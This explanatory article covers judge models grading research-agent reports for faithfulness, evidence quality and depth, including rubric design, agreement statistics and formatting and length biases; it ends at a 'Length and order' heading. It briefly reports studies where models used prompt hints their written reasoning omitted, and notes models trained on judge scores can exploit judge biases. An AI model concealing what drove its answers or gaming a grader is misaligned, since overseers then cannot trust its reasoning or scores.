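# Using judge models to grade faithfulness, analytical depth and evidence quality in agent outputs

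## What a judge model is asked to grade

A judge model, or judge, is a language model that grades the output of another model. Developers turned to judges because AI systems, including research agents, now write more than people have time to read. An agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools such as a web search and using what they return to choose the next step, until it can deliver a result. A research agent delivers a long written answer with citations, a product that companies such as OpenAI and Google offer under the name "deep research". Someone who relies on such an answer needs to know whether the cited sources support its claims, whether those sources deserve trust, and whether the answer explains its findings or only lists them. These qualities are harder to check than headings or a summary table, which anyone can see at a glance.

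### Agents, trajectories and reports

Suppose someone asks an agent whether a city's congestion charge reduced childhood asthma. The agent writes a few lines of reasoning about where to look, sends a query to a search engine and gets back a list of pages. It reasons again, opens a page, receives the text, and continues this way for many steps. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a test of judges for research agents, defines an execution as a triple (q, τ, y), where q is the question, τ is the trajectory and y is the final long answer, or report. The trajectory is a sequence of steps, each containing a piece of reasoning, a tool call and the tool's response. Most readers see only the report, while the trajectory is stored in a log.

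Reports run from 5,000 to more than 50,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), 10 to 100 times the length of an ordinary chatbot answer, according to Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, estimated that even an evaluator with a doctorate needs 30 to 60 minutes to review one report thoroughly. To check their automatic grader against people, they had three experts score four reports on each of 50 tasks. This took 225 hours, or about 22 minutes per expert per report, which is less than their estimate for a thorough review. For *ReportLogic* (2026), a benchmark of logical quality, three annotators compared every pair of reports, and each was paid about $28 per pair. Du and colleagues' judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, cost 13 cents per query in 2025.

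Some grading schemes require more verdicts than people could give. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has 44,102 criteria for 144 research tasks, or about 306 per task. Grading sixteen agents on all of them takes roughly 700,000 verdicts. Human reviewers checked the judge on 3,695 verdicts.

### The prompt, the material and the verdict

A judge's prompt contains an instruction, the question the agent had to answer, and the material to grade. For a comparison of two responses, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, write the prompt as P = (I, Q, R₁, R₂), where I is the instruction, Q is the question, and R₁ and R₂ are the responses. The verdict, y = J(P), is the response that the judge J picks. Most judges also write out some reasoning. Typed decision models, a newer kind of judge, write nothing and return a probability for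 each allowed verdict, which made them 37 times cheaper than ordinary 2026 judges in Lukassen and colleagues' tests.

A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) tells the judge to act as an expert evaluator, rate a response from 1 to 10 "for helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity", and give its reasoning before the score. Prompts like this are common. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of the field, found that most approaches to grading reports ask a judge directly about general qualities such as factuality, structure and readability. But an accurate but muddled report could get the same score as a clear one full of mistakes. The score could also reflect neither accuracy nor clarity, since rich formatting and even fake references have swayed judges in earlier experiments.

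What a judge can grade also depends on what its prompt contains. Du and colleagues strip all citations from a report before their main judge scores its quality, because long or complicated citation styles can interfere with the scoring. That judge therefore cannot check whether the citations support the report's claims. A separate judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checks this by comparing one statement with the text of the web page cited for it and answering "support" or "not support". Neither judge receives the agent's trajectory, so neither could detect that the agent cited a page it never opened.

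### Pointwise, pairwise and rubric-based judging

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) was the first systematic study of judge models. It used GPT-4 and other models to grade chat assistants' answers. Benchmarks that use judge models to grade full research reports, such as DeepResearch Bench and ResearchRubrics, followed in 2025.

In pointwise judging, the judge scores one output alone. This gives an absolute grade, which is useful when a developer wants to know whether a report is good enough to use. However, Du and colleagues found in early trials that judges gave uniformly high scores to reports they saw in isolation, which hid real differences. To address this, they showed the judge a strong reference report alongside each one and had it score both.

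In pairwise judging, the judge picks the better of two outputs or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues expected these comparisons to be more stable than absolute scores when the judge model changes. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. In *CompareDR*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had nine agents answer 40 tasks, which gave 36 pairs per task and 1,440 in all. They ran every pair twice, swapping the order of the reports, because a judge may favour whichever comes first. Including pointwise scoring and source checks, the evaluation used at least 688 million tokens, nearly two million per report. A preference also doesn't show whether either report is good, so Wu and colleagues use both methods. For a market analysis, the judge might check in the pointwise audit that a spending estimate states its population and assumptions. In the pairwise comparison, it might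 decide whether a model of future scenarios in one report contributes more to the task than a breakdown of consumer groups in the other.

Rubric-based judging replaces the overall impression with many small verdicts. A criterion is one stated requirement, and a rubric is a set of criteria, often with weights. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the main attraction: every task can have its own criteria, and the judge has neither to compare two outputs nor to calibrate a numerical scale. In Sharma and colleagues' version the judge marks each criterion as satisfied (1), partially satisfied (0.5) or not satisfied (0). Weights run from −5 to 5, with negative weights for faults. The score is

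$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$ and $m_i$ the judge's mark. Imagine a rubric for the asthma question with three criteria: the report answers the question (weight 5), it explains why studies disagree (weight 3), and it counts one source several times over as if it were several (weight −4). A report that answers the question, explains nothing and commits the fault scores (5 + 0 − 4)/8, or 0.125. Huang and colleagues collect the same three marks but count a partial success as a failure.

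The word "rubric" can also refer to a list of score options for the judge to choose from, which makes the task resemble a multiple-choice question. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) studies rubrics of this kind. A judge using one can still give a single overall grade.

### An invented report and three qualities

Suppose the agent delivers a report on the congestion charge with neat headings, a summary table and ten factual claims. Eight of the claims have one citation each, and the other two have none. Only six of the eight citations support their claims, and three of those six supported claims rest on the same press release. The report also lists conflicting findings, some pointing to less asthma after the charge and some to no change, without explaining the conflict.

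Its format compliance is excellent, meaning that it meets every requirement of layout, headings and citation style. Three other qualities are in doubt.

Faithfulness is agreement between what a report states and the sources or trajectory it is supposed to be based on. The two bad citations are failures of faithfulness. Evidence quality is how reliable, independent, current and sufficient the evidence behind a claim is. The three claims cited to the press release may match it word for word, which would make them faithful, but the evidence for them is weak because it all comes from that one press release. Analytical depth is how far a report explains, compares, weighs and draws justified conclusions. This report fails on depth because it gives two contradictory answers about whether the charge worked and doesn't help the reader choose between them.

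Each quality can occur alone:

- A report that accurately repeats ten statements from a single campaign leaflet is faithful, on poor evidence and with no analysis.
- A report that draws on several large independent studies, gets their results wrong and strings them together without comment has good evidence behind it and nothing else.
- A report that carefully weighs rival explanations for a fall in asthma, using blog posts that it misquotes, has depth alone.

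Real agents show milder versions of the same split. Wu and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as their main judge. LongCat-DeepResearch scored 82.64 out of 100 for reasoning and ChatGPT Deep Research scored 74.83, but ChatGPT led on evidence by about two and a half points. Kimi Researcher had the most readable reports of the nine agents but trailed LongCat by more than twelve points on reasoning. The reasoning gaps are more trustworthy than the evidence gap because the judge agreed with human annotators in 78.75% of comparisons on reasoning and only 58.75% on evidence.

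Benchmarks define these qualities differently, and their labels can mislead. Wu and colleagues' "evidence" covers both the quality of sources and how well they support claims, so it mixes evidence quality with faithfulness. Their "reasoning" covers analytical depth, stated assumptions and valid inferences. Du and colleagues define depth as analysis of causes, impacts and trends, but in DRBench Pro "depth" measures how far a report follows a chain of linked facts taken from Wikipedia. A report could do well on that measure by stating each fact in the chain without analyzing what the facts mean together.

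### Three meanings of faithfulness

The most familiar sense of faithfulness is faithfulness to a source. The judge needs the claim and the source text to grade whether the claim follows from the source.

Faithfulness to the trajectory is separate from faithfulness to sources. The asthma report might state that the agent compared hospital admissions before and after the charge when the log contains no such comparison. Checking the cited pages can't reveal this, because the false statement is about the agent's own work. A claim can also be faithful to only one of the two. An agent may cite a page it never opened that happens to support the claim. Or a search tool may return a garbled summary of a study, and the report may repeat it exactly, which matches the trajectory but misstates the study.

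Researchers who study how models reason use "faithfulness" in yet another way, to mean that a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the prompt influences the answer only through the written reasoning. In unfaithful reasoning, the prompt also influences the answer directly, and the written reasoning may be a plausible story that had no effect on the answer. There is good evidence that this happens. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models frequently based their answers on a hint in the prompt but didn't mention the hint in their reasoning.

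A judge that only reads the trajectory cannot detect this, however capable it is, because the written steps may look flawless. Researchers have to intervene on the reasoning or look inside the model. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes the usual tests, such as inserting mistakes into the reasoning to see whether the answer changes, and replacing the reasoning with meaningless tokens to see whether the answer stays the same. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) tracks how the model's internal states develop as it writes. Researchers usually call this property reasoning faithfulness or chain-of-thought faithfulness. The longer names are worth keeping so that plain "faithfulness" can mean agreement with sources and trajectory, which a judge can check by reading.

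### Measuring agreement with people

Judge models can themselves be tested, and the results are often discouraging. *Time to REFLECT* measured how often judges scored an original above a copy with a planted error, and no judge reached 55% overall accuracy. Four statistics recur in such studies.

Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which the judge and a human give the same verdict. Wu and colleagues' full method, with GPT-5.5 as the main judge, matched the human verdict on 69 of 80 pairs of reports, or 86.25%. Such figures need to be compared with chance agreement, which Zheng and colleagues put at 33% if ties are a third option and 50% if ties are left out. Their own GPT-4 judge of 2023 agreed with people on 66% of votes with ties included and 85% without them.

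Cohen's kappa takes the baseline out:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the two sides agree, and $p_e$ is the share in which they would agree by luck alone, given how often each side uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Wu and colleagues' 86.25% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.746, which implies chance agreement of about 46%.

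Balanced accuracy corrects for lopsided data by averaging the judge's accuracy on satisfied criteria and its accuracy on unsatisfied ones, so guessing gives 50%. In the asthma report, a judge that approves all eight citations without reading them is right on six, an agreement of 75%. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, the average of 100% on the good citations and 0% on the bad ones, and its kappa is 0. A judge that approves the six good citations and catches one of the two bad ones reaches 87.5% agreement, 75% balanced accuracy and a kappa of 0.6.

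Rank correlation measures how closely a judge model and experts agree when each ranks the same set of reports. It runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. Kendall's correlation is the share of report pairs that both sides put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A variant, tau-b, allows for ties. Spearman's correlation is based on the difference between the two ranks each report receives. If experts rank four reports A, B, C, D and the judge ranks them A, C, B, D, they agree on five of the six pairs, so Kendall's correlation is 5/6 − 1/6, or 0.67, while Spearman's is 0.8. Spearman's is usually higher, so comparing one study's Spearman correlation with another's Kendall correlation tends to make agreement in the first study look stronger than it is relative to the second.

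Whether a judge appears to outdo people can depend on the choice of statistic. In *DEER* (2025), five judge models with expert guidance in their prompts averaged 0.84 on pairwise agreement with human graders, above the humans' 0.79 with each other. On Spearman's correlation, the judges were slightly lower than the humans, at 0.71 compared with 0.74.

Whether a study correlates averages or single reports matters just as much. Du and colleagues' 2025 judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, had a Pearson correlation (which uses scores instead of ranks) of 0.995 with experts on the average scores of four agents. Task by task, the Spearman correlation was 0.59, even after they dropped 13 of the 50 tasks because the experts' own scores were too inconsistent. Errors on single reports cancel out in an average over 50 tasks, so a judge that ranks agents almost perfectly may still grade individual reports poorly.

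## Writing criteria that a judge can decide

"Is this good research?" is too loose a question for a judge model, because two judges can interpret "good" differently and give opposite but defensible answers about the same report. A rubric defines the term beforehand. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, lists four properties that a rubric should have: explicit wording, an organized structure, criteria that don't depend on one another, and verdicts that a second judge could reproduce. To achieve these, the rubric writer names a quality, identifies an observable sign of it, splits compound requirements, and fixes the reference material and its date. It makes sense to choose the verdicts, weights and penalties only after these steps.

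### From a quality to an observable sign

One sign of analytical depth in the report on the congestion charge would be a passage explaining why some studies found less asthma after the charge and others found no change. Two judges have a fair chance of agreeing on whether the report contains such a passage.

Words like "clear" and "sufficient" don't identify anything specific for a judge to check. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) rejects a rubric that awards ten points if a summary is "clear and sufficiently detailed", because the grader has to invent the threshold. It accepts subjective words if the rubric makes them concrete with a checklist, a number, examples or a decision rule. One such rule counts a term as clear when the text defines it and gives an example.

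A criterion should also contain only one requirement. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) calls a criterion atomic if it has exactly one requirement that a response can fail independently. "The report compares the studies and explains their differences" has two, so the judge has to guess how to grade a report that compares the studies without explaining their differences. Splitting the criterion fixes this but changes the score. If both halves keep the original weight of 4, together they are worth 8, so the criterion's author should divide the weight between them. A report can then earn half the points by meeting only one part. If neither part is useful alone, it is better to keep one criterion and state that both parts must be present.

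The judge needs something to check the response against. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) advises putting the answer in the criterion, so "mentions the capital city of Canada" should be rewritten to name Ottawa. A source document is too long to put in a criterion, so it has to go in the judge's prompt. *PReMISE* (2026) requires that a judge be able to decide a criterion from the prompt and the response alone, and a faithfulness criterion meets this requirement only if the prompt includes the source text.

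Dates matter in criteria because web pages and facts change. "Gives the admissions figures for 2025" has a fixed meaning, unlike "gives the latest admissions figures". One task in ResearchRubrics, the benchmark by Sharma and colleagues, is to write a plan for July 4, 2025 in Washington, and its rubric deducts 4 points if the plan describes events from other years. An agent that runs the task in 2026 will find different web pages from those available when the rubric was written.

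### Three criteria rewritten

The table applies these steps to the congestion-charge report, with one criterion for each quality.

| Quality | Too vague | Decidable | What the judge needs besides the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The report is accurate and well cited. | The page cited for the fall in asthma admissions gives the same percentage as the report. | The text of the cited page, saved on the day the agent ran |
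| Evidence quality | The report uses reliable, independent sources. | For its claim that asthma fell, the report cites at least two studies that use separate patient data. | A dated list of the relevant studies and the data each one used |
| Analytical depth | The analysis is deep and insightful. | The report gives a reason why some studies found less asthma and others found no change (e.g. different follow-up periods or age groups). | Nothing |

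The vague faithfulness criterion mixes matching the source with being correct, and a report can match a source that is wrong. The rewritten version covers only one number, so the author has to write similar criteria for the other claims or have the judge repeat the check for every citation.

"At least two studies" is an arbitrary threshold, but it is explicit, so an expert who thinks the question needs four studies can change it. The criterion also stops the judge from counting a press release and five news stories about it as six pieces of evidence.

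A report can pass the depth criterion with a poor explanation, a weakness common in decidable criteria. The judge checks only whether the report gives an explanation, which is easier to agree on than whether the explanation is good. To also grade its quality, whoever writes the criteria needs another one, such as whether the explanation fits what the report says about the studies' methods.

### How experts wrote 2,593 criteria

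ResearchRubrics (2025) has 101 tasks and 2,593 criteria, with 20 to 43 criteria per task. Sharma and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, built it with more than 2,800 hours of human work. One expert drafted each task and its rubric, a second sent them back for revision until they were acceptable, and a third made the final changes. No language model drafted the criteria. The experts had strong backgrounds in science or engineering and chose subjects they knew, but were not specialists in the subject of each task.

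In one example, the rough draft of a criterion is whether an answer about social media "talked about different stuff like politics". The final version requires the answer to identify at least five domains of society and lists mental health, the economy and a few others as examples.

The criteria fall into six groups:

| Type of criterion | Share of all criteria |
|---|---|
| Implicit requirements (what an informed reader would expect without asking) | 39.4% |
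| Explicit requirements (what the task asks for) | 27.7% |
| Synthesis (connecting findings instead of listing them) | 15.8% |
| Clarity, organization and tone | 7.8% |
| Obeying the user's instructions, such as a required format | 5.8% |
| References | 3.5% |

References account for about 90 of the criteria in ResearchRubrics, fewer than one per task. These criteria are supposed to cover whether references support the claims, but the judge prompt that Sharma and colleagues published contains only the report and one criterion, not the source pages. A high score on ResearchRubrics is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness and better evidence that a report covers what experts expected.

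### Two verdicts or three

A judge can choose between "satisfied" and "not satisfied", or have "partially satisfied" as a third option. To find out which works better, Sharma and colleagues had nine experts grade 303 reports and compared their verdicts with those of three judge models from 2025: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

They measured agreement with macro-F1. Consider the verdict "satisfied". Precision is the share of the judge's "satisfied" verdicts that the experts also gave, and recall is the share of the experts' "satisfied" verdicts that the judge also gave. F1 combines them:

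$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for all the possible verdicts, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. The judges reached 0.72 to 0.76 with two possible verdicts, but only 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity and doesn't help tell good reports from bad ones.

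The gap of about 20 points is hard to interpret because random guessing would score 0.5 with two equally common verdicts but 0.33 with three. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.26 above guessing with two verdicts and 0.23 above it with three, which is 52% and 35% of the distance from guessing to perfect agreement. Agreement was therefore still better with two verdicts after accounting for guessing. Huang and colleagues also found higher agreement with two verdicts for each of the three judges they compared.

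One problem with "partially satisfied" is that people and judges draw its boundaries in different places. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three judges, including Claude 4 Sonnet, agreed with experts on 89–98% of the items that the experts marked as violated. They agreed on only 22–49% of the items that the experts marked as satisfied, probably because they read partial fulfilment more strictly. Their balanced accuracy was therefore somewhere between 56% and 74%. Splitting the requirement helps more than switching to a two-verdict scale, which still requires someone to decide whether a half-met requirement counts as satisfied.

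A third verdict causes less trouble when it has its own definition. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software specifications, judges could mark a criterion as "contradicted" as well as satisfied or unsatisfied, and agreement between pairs of judgments fell only from 94.1% to 92.3%. These figures measure agreement among judges, not with people. Still, separating "contradicted" from "unsatisfied" would suit faithfulness, where a page that contradicts a claim is worse than one that doesn't mention it.

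*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) defends the half verdict. When its researchers converted half verdicts to full ones, always counting them as correct, the new ranking of judges had almost no correlation with the old one (Spearman's 0.03). GPT-5.4, which had given half verdicts 28.2% of the time, gained 11.9 percentage points. However, this conversion was bound to favour judges that gave more half verdicts. Sharma and colleagues instead count every "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". The experiment still shows that the conversion rule can decide the result, so the author of the criteria should choose it before seeing any scores.

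Some judges use longer scales. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three scales and found that judges' scores matched people's best on a scale from 0 to 5, though the match varied with the task and the judge. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) has a judge rate from 1 to 10 how well a report matches one criterion. Scores from 7 to 9 all mean "largely aligns", and the prompt doesn't define the difference between a 7 and an 8. Two verdicts are the safer default for a checkable fact, while a short scale makes sense for a quality that comes in degrees, provided that each point has a description.

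The wording of the criteria also affected agreement. When Sharma and colleagues included short examples in their criteria, two-verdict agreement rose by one to three points of macro-F1. When they had a language model rewrite the criteria in more detail, agreement fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. They asked the model for a single sentence of about 100 words and told it to add "any information that may be missing", which helps to explain the drop because it invites requirements the experts never had in mind. The result is evidence against padding criteria, but not against using a model to shorten or split them.

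### Weights and penalties

ResearchRubrics divides the weighted sum of the marks by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose a report fully meets a criterion worth 5, half meets one worth 3, fails one worth 4, and commits a fault with a weight of −4:

$$S = \frac{5 \times 1 + 3 \times 0.5 + 4 \times 0 - 4 \times 1}{5 + 3 + 4} = \frac{2.5}{12} \approx 0.21$$

Without the fault the score would be 0.54, so that one penalty lowers it by a third of the full scale. If the judge could give only two verdicts, the half mark would become a zero and the score would fall to 1/12, or 0.08.

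Removing the half mark can also raise a score, because a judge that gives no credit for a partly met criterion also deducts nothing for a partial fault. In one of Sharma and colleagues' examples, an answer meets a criterion worth 5, fails one worth 3 and partly commits a fault worth −4. With three verdicts, the partial fault takes off 2 points and the answer scores 3 out of 8. With two verdicts, the judge treats the partial fault as no fault, and the answer scores 5 out of 8.

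Penalties need careful wording. A penalty criterion describes a fault, such as "The report makes claims about mental health without citations", so "satisfied" means the fault is present. A judge that reads "satisfied" as praise will score the criterion backwards, which is why the prompt in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* tells the judge not to reverse a criterion's direction. A rubric can also easily count one failure twice. If it gives 4 points for citing the main claim and deducts 4 for leaving it uncited, one missing citation changes the score by 8 points.

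Sharma and colleagues call criteria with weights of 4 or 5 (positive or negative) mandatory, meaning that an answer that doesn't meet the positive ones is fundamentally flawed. Their scoring formula doesn't enforce this, so a report can fail a mandatory criterion worth 5 points and still score 94% on a rubric with 80 positive points. Anyone using such a rubric to decide whether a report is fit to use should list mandatory failures separately. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, tests its mandatory criteria against imagined answers. A B+ answer should pass all of them, a C answer should fail one or two, and an answer that only restates the task should fail most.

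None of the three agents that Sharma and colleagues tested in 2025 reached 70%:

| Agent | Three verdicts | Two verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 67.7% | 61.5% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 66.4% | 59.7% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 56.6% | 48.7% |

The order is the same in both columns, but the scores differ by six to eight points, so they are not comparable across columns. The benchmark's public grader uses two verdicts.

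Implicit requirements accounted for the largest share of failures. According to the paper's text, implicit requirements and synthesis together account for 45–50% of failures, but its chart shows 45–49% for implicit requirements alone and 25–29% for synthesis. The shares add up to more than 100% because each is averaged over only the tasks that have that type of criterion. Implicit requirements make up 39.4% of criteria, so their share of failures is only moderately high. Synthesis is more overrepresented, since it makes up only 15.8% of criteria. Judges and experts also disagreed slightly more often about synthesis and references than about most other types, so the criteria closest to depth and evidence quality are among those on which the judge's verdicts are least reliable.

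### When layout outweighs content

Weights can't fix a rubric that has the wrong criteria. A rubric might have ten criteria worth one point each. Six require a title, a summary, section headings, a table, a consistent citation style and a length within the limit. The other four require supported claims, independent evidence, an explanation of conflicting results and a justified conclusion. A report with invented findings and no supported claims can still score 60% by meeting the six layout criteria.

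If the four content criteria are worth 5 points each, the same report gets 6/26, or 23%. This is better, but a reader who sees "23%" can't tell whether the report had a few good findings or only good headings. With separate scores of 100% for layout and 0% for content, the reader can see that only the layout was good.

*DRACO* (2026) separates its scores in this way. It has 100 tasks and 3,934 criteria, and it grades factual accuracy, breadth and depth of analysis, presentation, and citations on separate axes. About half of the criteria concern accuracy and 14% concern presentation, which includes readability and an objective tone as well as layout. These are some of the results from February 2026, with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge:

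| Agent | Accuracy | Breadth and depth | Presentation | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research (with Claude Opus 4.6) | 67.9 | 66.0 | 90.3 | 64.6 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 54.9 | 59.9 | 87.1 | 51.5 |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 51.4 | 51.4 | 63.2 | 45.8 |

Gemini's reports were almost as well presented as Perplexity's but scored 13 points lower on both accuracy and citations, so someone who judged the two by appearance would have thought them nearly equal.

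DRACO's penalties are much heavier than those in ResearchRubrics. They typically run from −10 to −25, but a report loses 50 points for harmful clinical guidance and can lose 500 for a dangerous medical recommendation. The highest positive weight is 20, so the largest penalty cancels 25 criteria of that weight and works as a veto. DRACO also raises negative scores to zero, so a report with one dangerous recommendation may score the same as a report with five. The public grader for ResearchRubrics leaves negative scores unchanged.

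DRACO's second measure, the pass rate, ignores weights and counts each avoided fault as a pass. It is less sensitive to disagreements about weights, but it gives credit for writing nothing. Because 415 of the criteria describe faults, an empty report would pass about 11% of all criteria and 32% of the presentation criteria, although its weighted score would be zero.

Perplexity published DRACO and sells one of the agents that the benchmark ranks. It released the benchmark alongside an upgrade of that agent, according to TestingCatalog's *Perplexity launches advanced Deep Research for Max users*, and the agent came first on every axis. Some of the design worked against the company, which drew the tasks from requests where its own users had been dissatisfied and sent tasks back for revision if its agent scored above 90%. Still, Perplexity chose the tasks, the judge and its competitors' settings,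 so an outside replication would be better evidence than the published ranking.

DRACO scores depend heavily on the judge, so they are hard to interpret without knowing which one was used. The top agent got 70.5% from Gemini 3 Pro, 75.5% from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50.4% from GPT-5.2. All three judges ranked the same four systems highest, in the same order, but Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 agent swapped places lower down.

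### Rubrics by experts and rubrics by models

Expert rubrics are slow to write. For *DRACO*, an expert took 45 to 60 minutes to write each first draft with a language model's help, and each draft then went through two rounds of review. Having the judge write its own criteria would take much less expert time.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, tested how rubrics affect judges' accuracy on 1,147 pairs of answers. They selected difficult pairs, including many where the worse answer was longer or better formatted. Seven judges, among them GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, picked the better answer 39–57% of the time without a rubric and 47–60% of the time with a rubric they wrote themselves. With a human-written rubric, the same judges reached 73–85%. The pairs come from chat, coding and similar tasks, so the gap may be larger or smaller for research reports.

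The models' rubrics missed much of what people considered essential. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered 26–54% of the human criteria, and 54–76% of the criteria they produced matched no human one. For example, one user asked for code to convert every SQL query into another query language, which isn't feasible. The human rubric required the answer to say so. The model's rubric instead required particular programming tools, and the judge then preferred an answer that falsely claimed to handle every query. A research agent similarly has to say when the evidence can't settle a question.

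More computation didn't help. GPT-4o mini's score fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when it sampled 32 rubrics instead of four. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with just two human criteria per task, well above any judge that generated its own rubric. But human criteria don't guarantee a correct verdict. One judge marked an answer as failing a required criterion but still chose it for its better explanation.

There is less direct evidence for research tasks. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared model-written rubrics with human-written ones, including those of ResearchRubrics, and found little resemblance when the model had no examples. Showing the model human rubrics for similar tasks increased the resemblance. But resemblance is an imperfect test, since a criterion no expert thought of may still be good.

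*FinResearchBench II* (2026) does not use experts to write its criteria. Its pipeline generates a large pool of criteria for 104 financial questions, then keeps those that judges agree on and that separate the ten systems tested. A drawback of the second filter is that it could remove a criterion that every system fails, such as admitting that the data are too weak for a forecast, while keeping one about tables.

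A more promising compromise is for people to supply the knowledge and models to draft the criteria. For *KWBench*, at least three models work independently to write criteria from the same notes, which include the correct answer and the errors that a weak response would probably make. If a response with those errors would pass the mandatory criteria, the rubric is too easy. Someone writing a rubric for the asthma question could also start by listing the likely errors, such as treating a press release as a study.

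Applying a rubric is a separate skill from writing one. *Rubricon* (2026) tested this skill by giving judges expert-written criteria and comparing more than 3,400 of their verdicts with those of experts. GPT-5 mini did best of four models, and its verdicts were consistent across eight runs on 97.2% of criteria. The 97.2% figure measures only consistency, and a judge can make the same mistake in all eight runs.

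### Task-specific and general criteria

A task-specific criterion can list the studies that any report on congestion charges and asthma ought to discuss. A general criterion, such as "each cited page supports the sentence that cites it", applies to every topic, so you can reuse it unchanged.

The main argument for general criteria is that they make scores comparable across tasks. If every task has its own rubric, a score of 70% on one and 60% on another may only mean that the second rubric was stricter. *DEER* raises this objection and applies one fixed rubric to all 50 of its tasks. The argument against a fixed rubric is that the judge can't detect a missing study or a misunderstood law without being told about it, so *DEER* also gives the judge an expert's notes on what each report should cover. As a compromise, *RubricAtlas* (2026) derives criteria for each type of report from what expert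 reports of that type have in common.

*Dr. Bench* (2025) uses both task-specific and general rubrics for its 214 tasks, a combination that suits the three qualities well. The standard for faithfulness is the same for every report, so general criteria can cover most of it as long as the judge receives the right source text. Evidence quality needs both kinds of criteria, because independence always matters but the number of good studies available depends on the question. Depth relies most on task-specific criteria, since only someone who knows the asthma studies can say which disagreement a good report has to explain.

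## Keeping format, length and style out of the score

Even with good criteria, a judge is exposed to the report's headings and confident tone while it grades. Style is visible throughout a text, while an error is usually in one place. In the report on the congestion charge, the layout is tidy on every page, but each bad citation takes up one sentence and looks just like the good ones. A judge prompted to grade overall "quality" therefore has plenty of evidence about appearance and very little about the errors.

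Clear formatting or polished writing can raise a judge's scores on unrelated criteria. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google's guidance of October 2026 calls this a halo effect. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) proposes detecting such departures from the rubric by measuring how much of a judge's overall verdict its own rubric explains. The problem is worse when developers train a model on a judge's scores, because the model can learn to exploit the judge's biases.

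### The same answer in markdown and in prose

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured the effect of formatting directly. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 answers in two versions with the same content, one in markdown (a simple markup for headings, bullet points and bold type) and one in plain prose. Five judges compared each pair in both orders and could choose either answer or a tie. An unbiased judge would call a tie, so the style bias is

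$$b = P(\text{prefers markdown}) - P(\text{prefers prose})$$

where 0 means no preference and 1 means that the judge always prefers markdown. Soumik measured length bias in the same way, with pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other.

| Judge | Style bias | Length bias | Markdown choices on the 30 pairs that people also read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 97% |
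| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 53% |

With only 50 pairs, GPT-4o's +0.10 could easily be chance, but the other four biases are too large to explain that easily. Position bias, the tendency to favour whichever answer comes first, was at most 0.04 for every judge.

To test whether readers share the preference, two people, one of them Soumik, read 30 of the pairs and chose the version they would rather read and use. They chose markdown 57% of the time, compared with 73–97% for four of the judges, and agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, which is close to chance. The 57% has a margin of error of about 13 points, so Llama's 73% is just outside the human range and the other three judges are well outside it. The experiments ran from April to June 2025, and newer judges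 may behave differently.

Of the remedies Soumik compared, making the judge reason step by step before its verdict reduced style bias the most, but only from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. It also shifted Claude and GPT-4o towards preferring longer answers, with GPT-4o's length bias rising from −0.04 to +0.26. Showing the judge the answers in both orders changed style bias by at most 0.06.

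Judging each pair of answers in both orders, with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning, gave the highest agreement with people on ordinary chat answers. Claude's agreement rose from 58.0% to 69.5%, but its style bias also rose slightly, to 0.73, so better agreement with people doesn't show that a judge has stopped rewarding layout.

### Length and order

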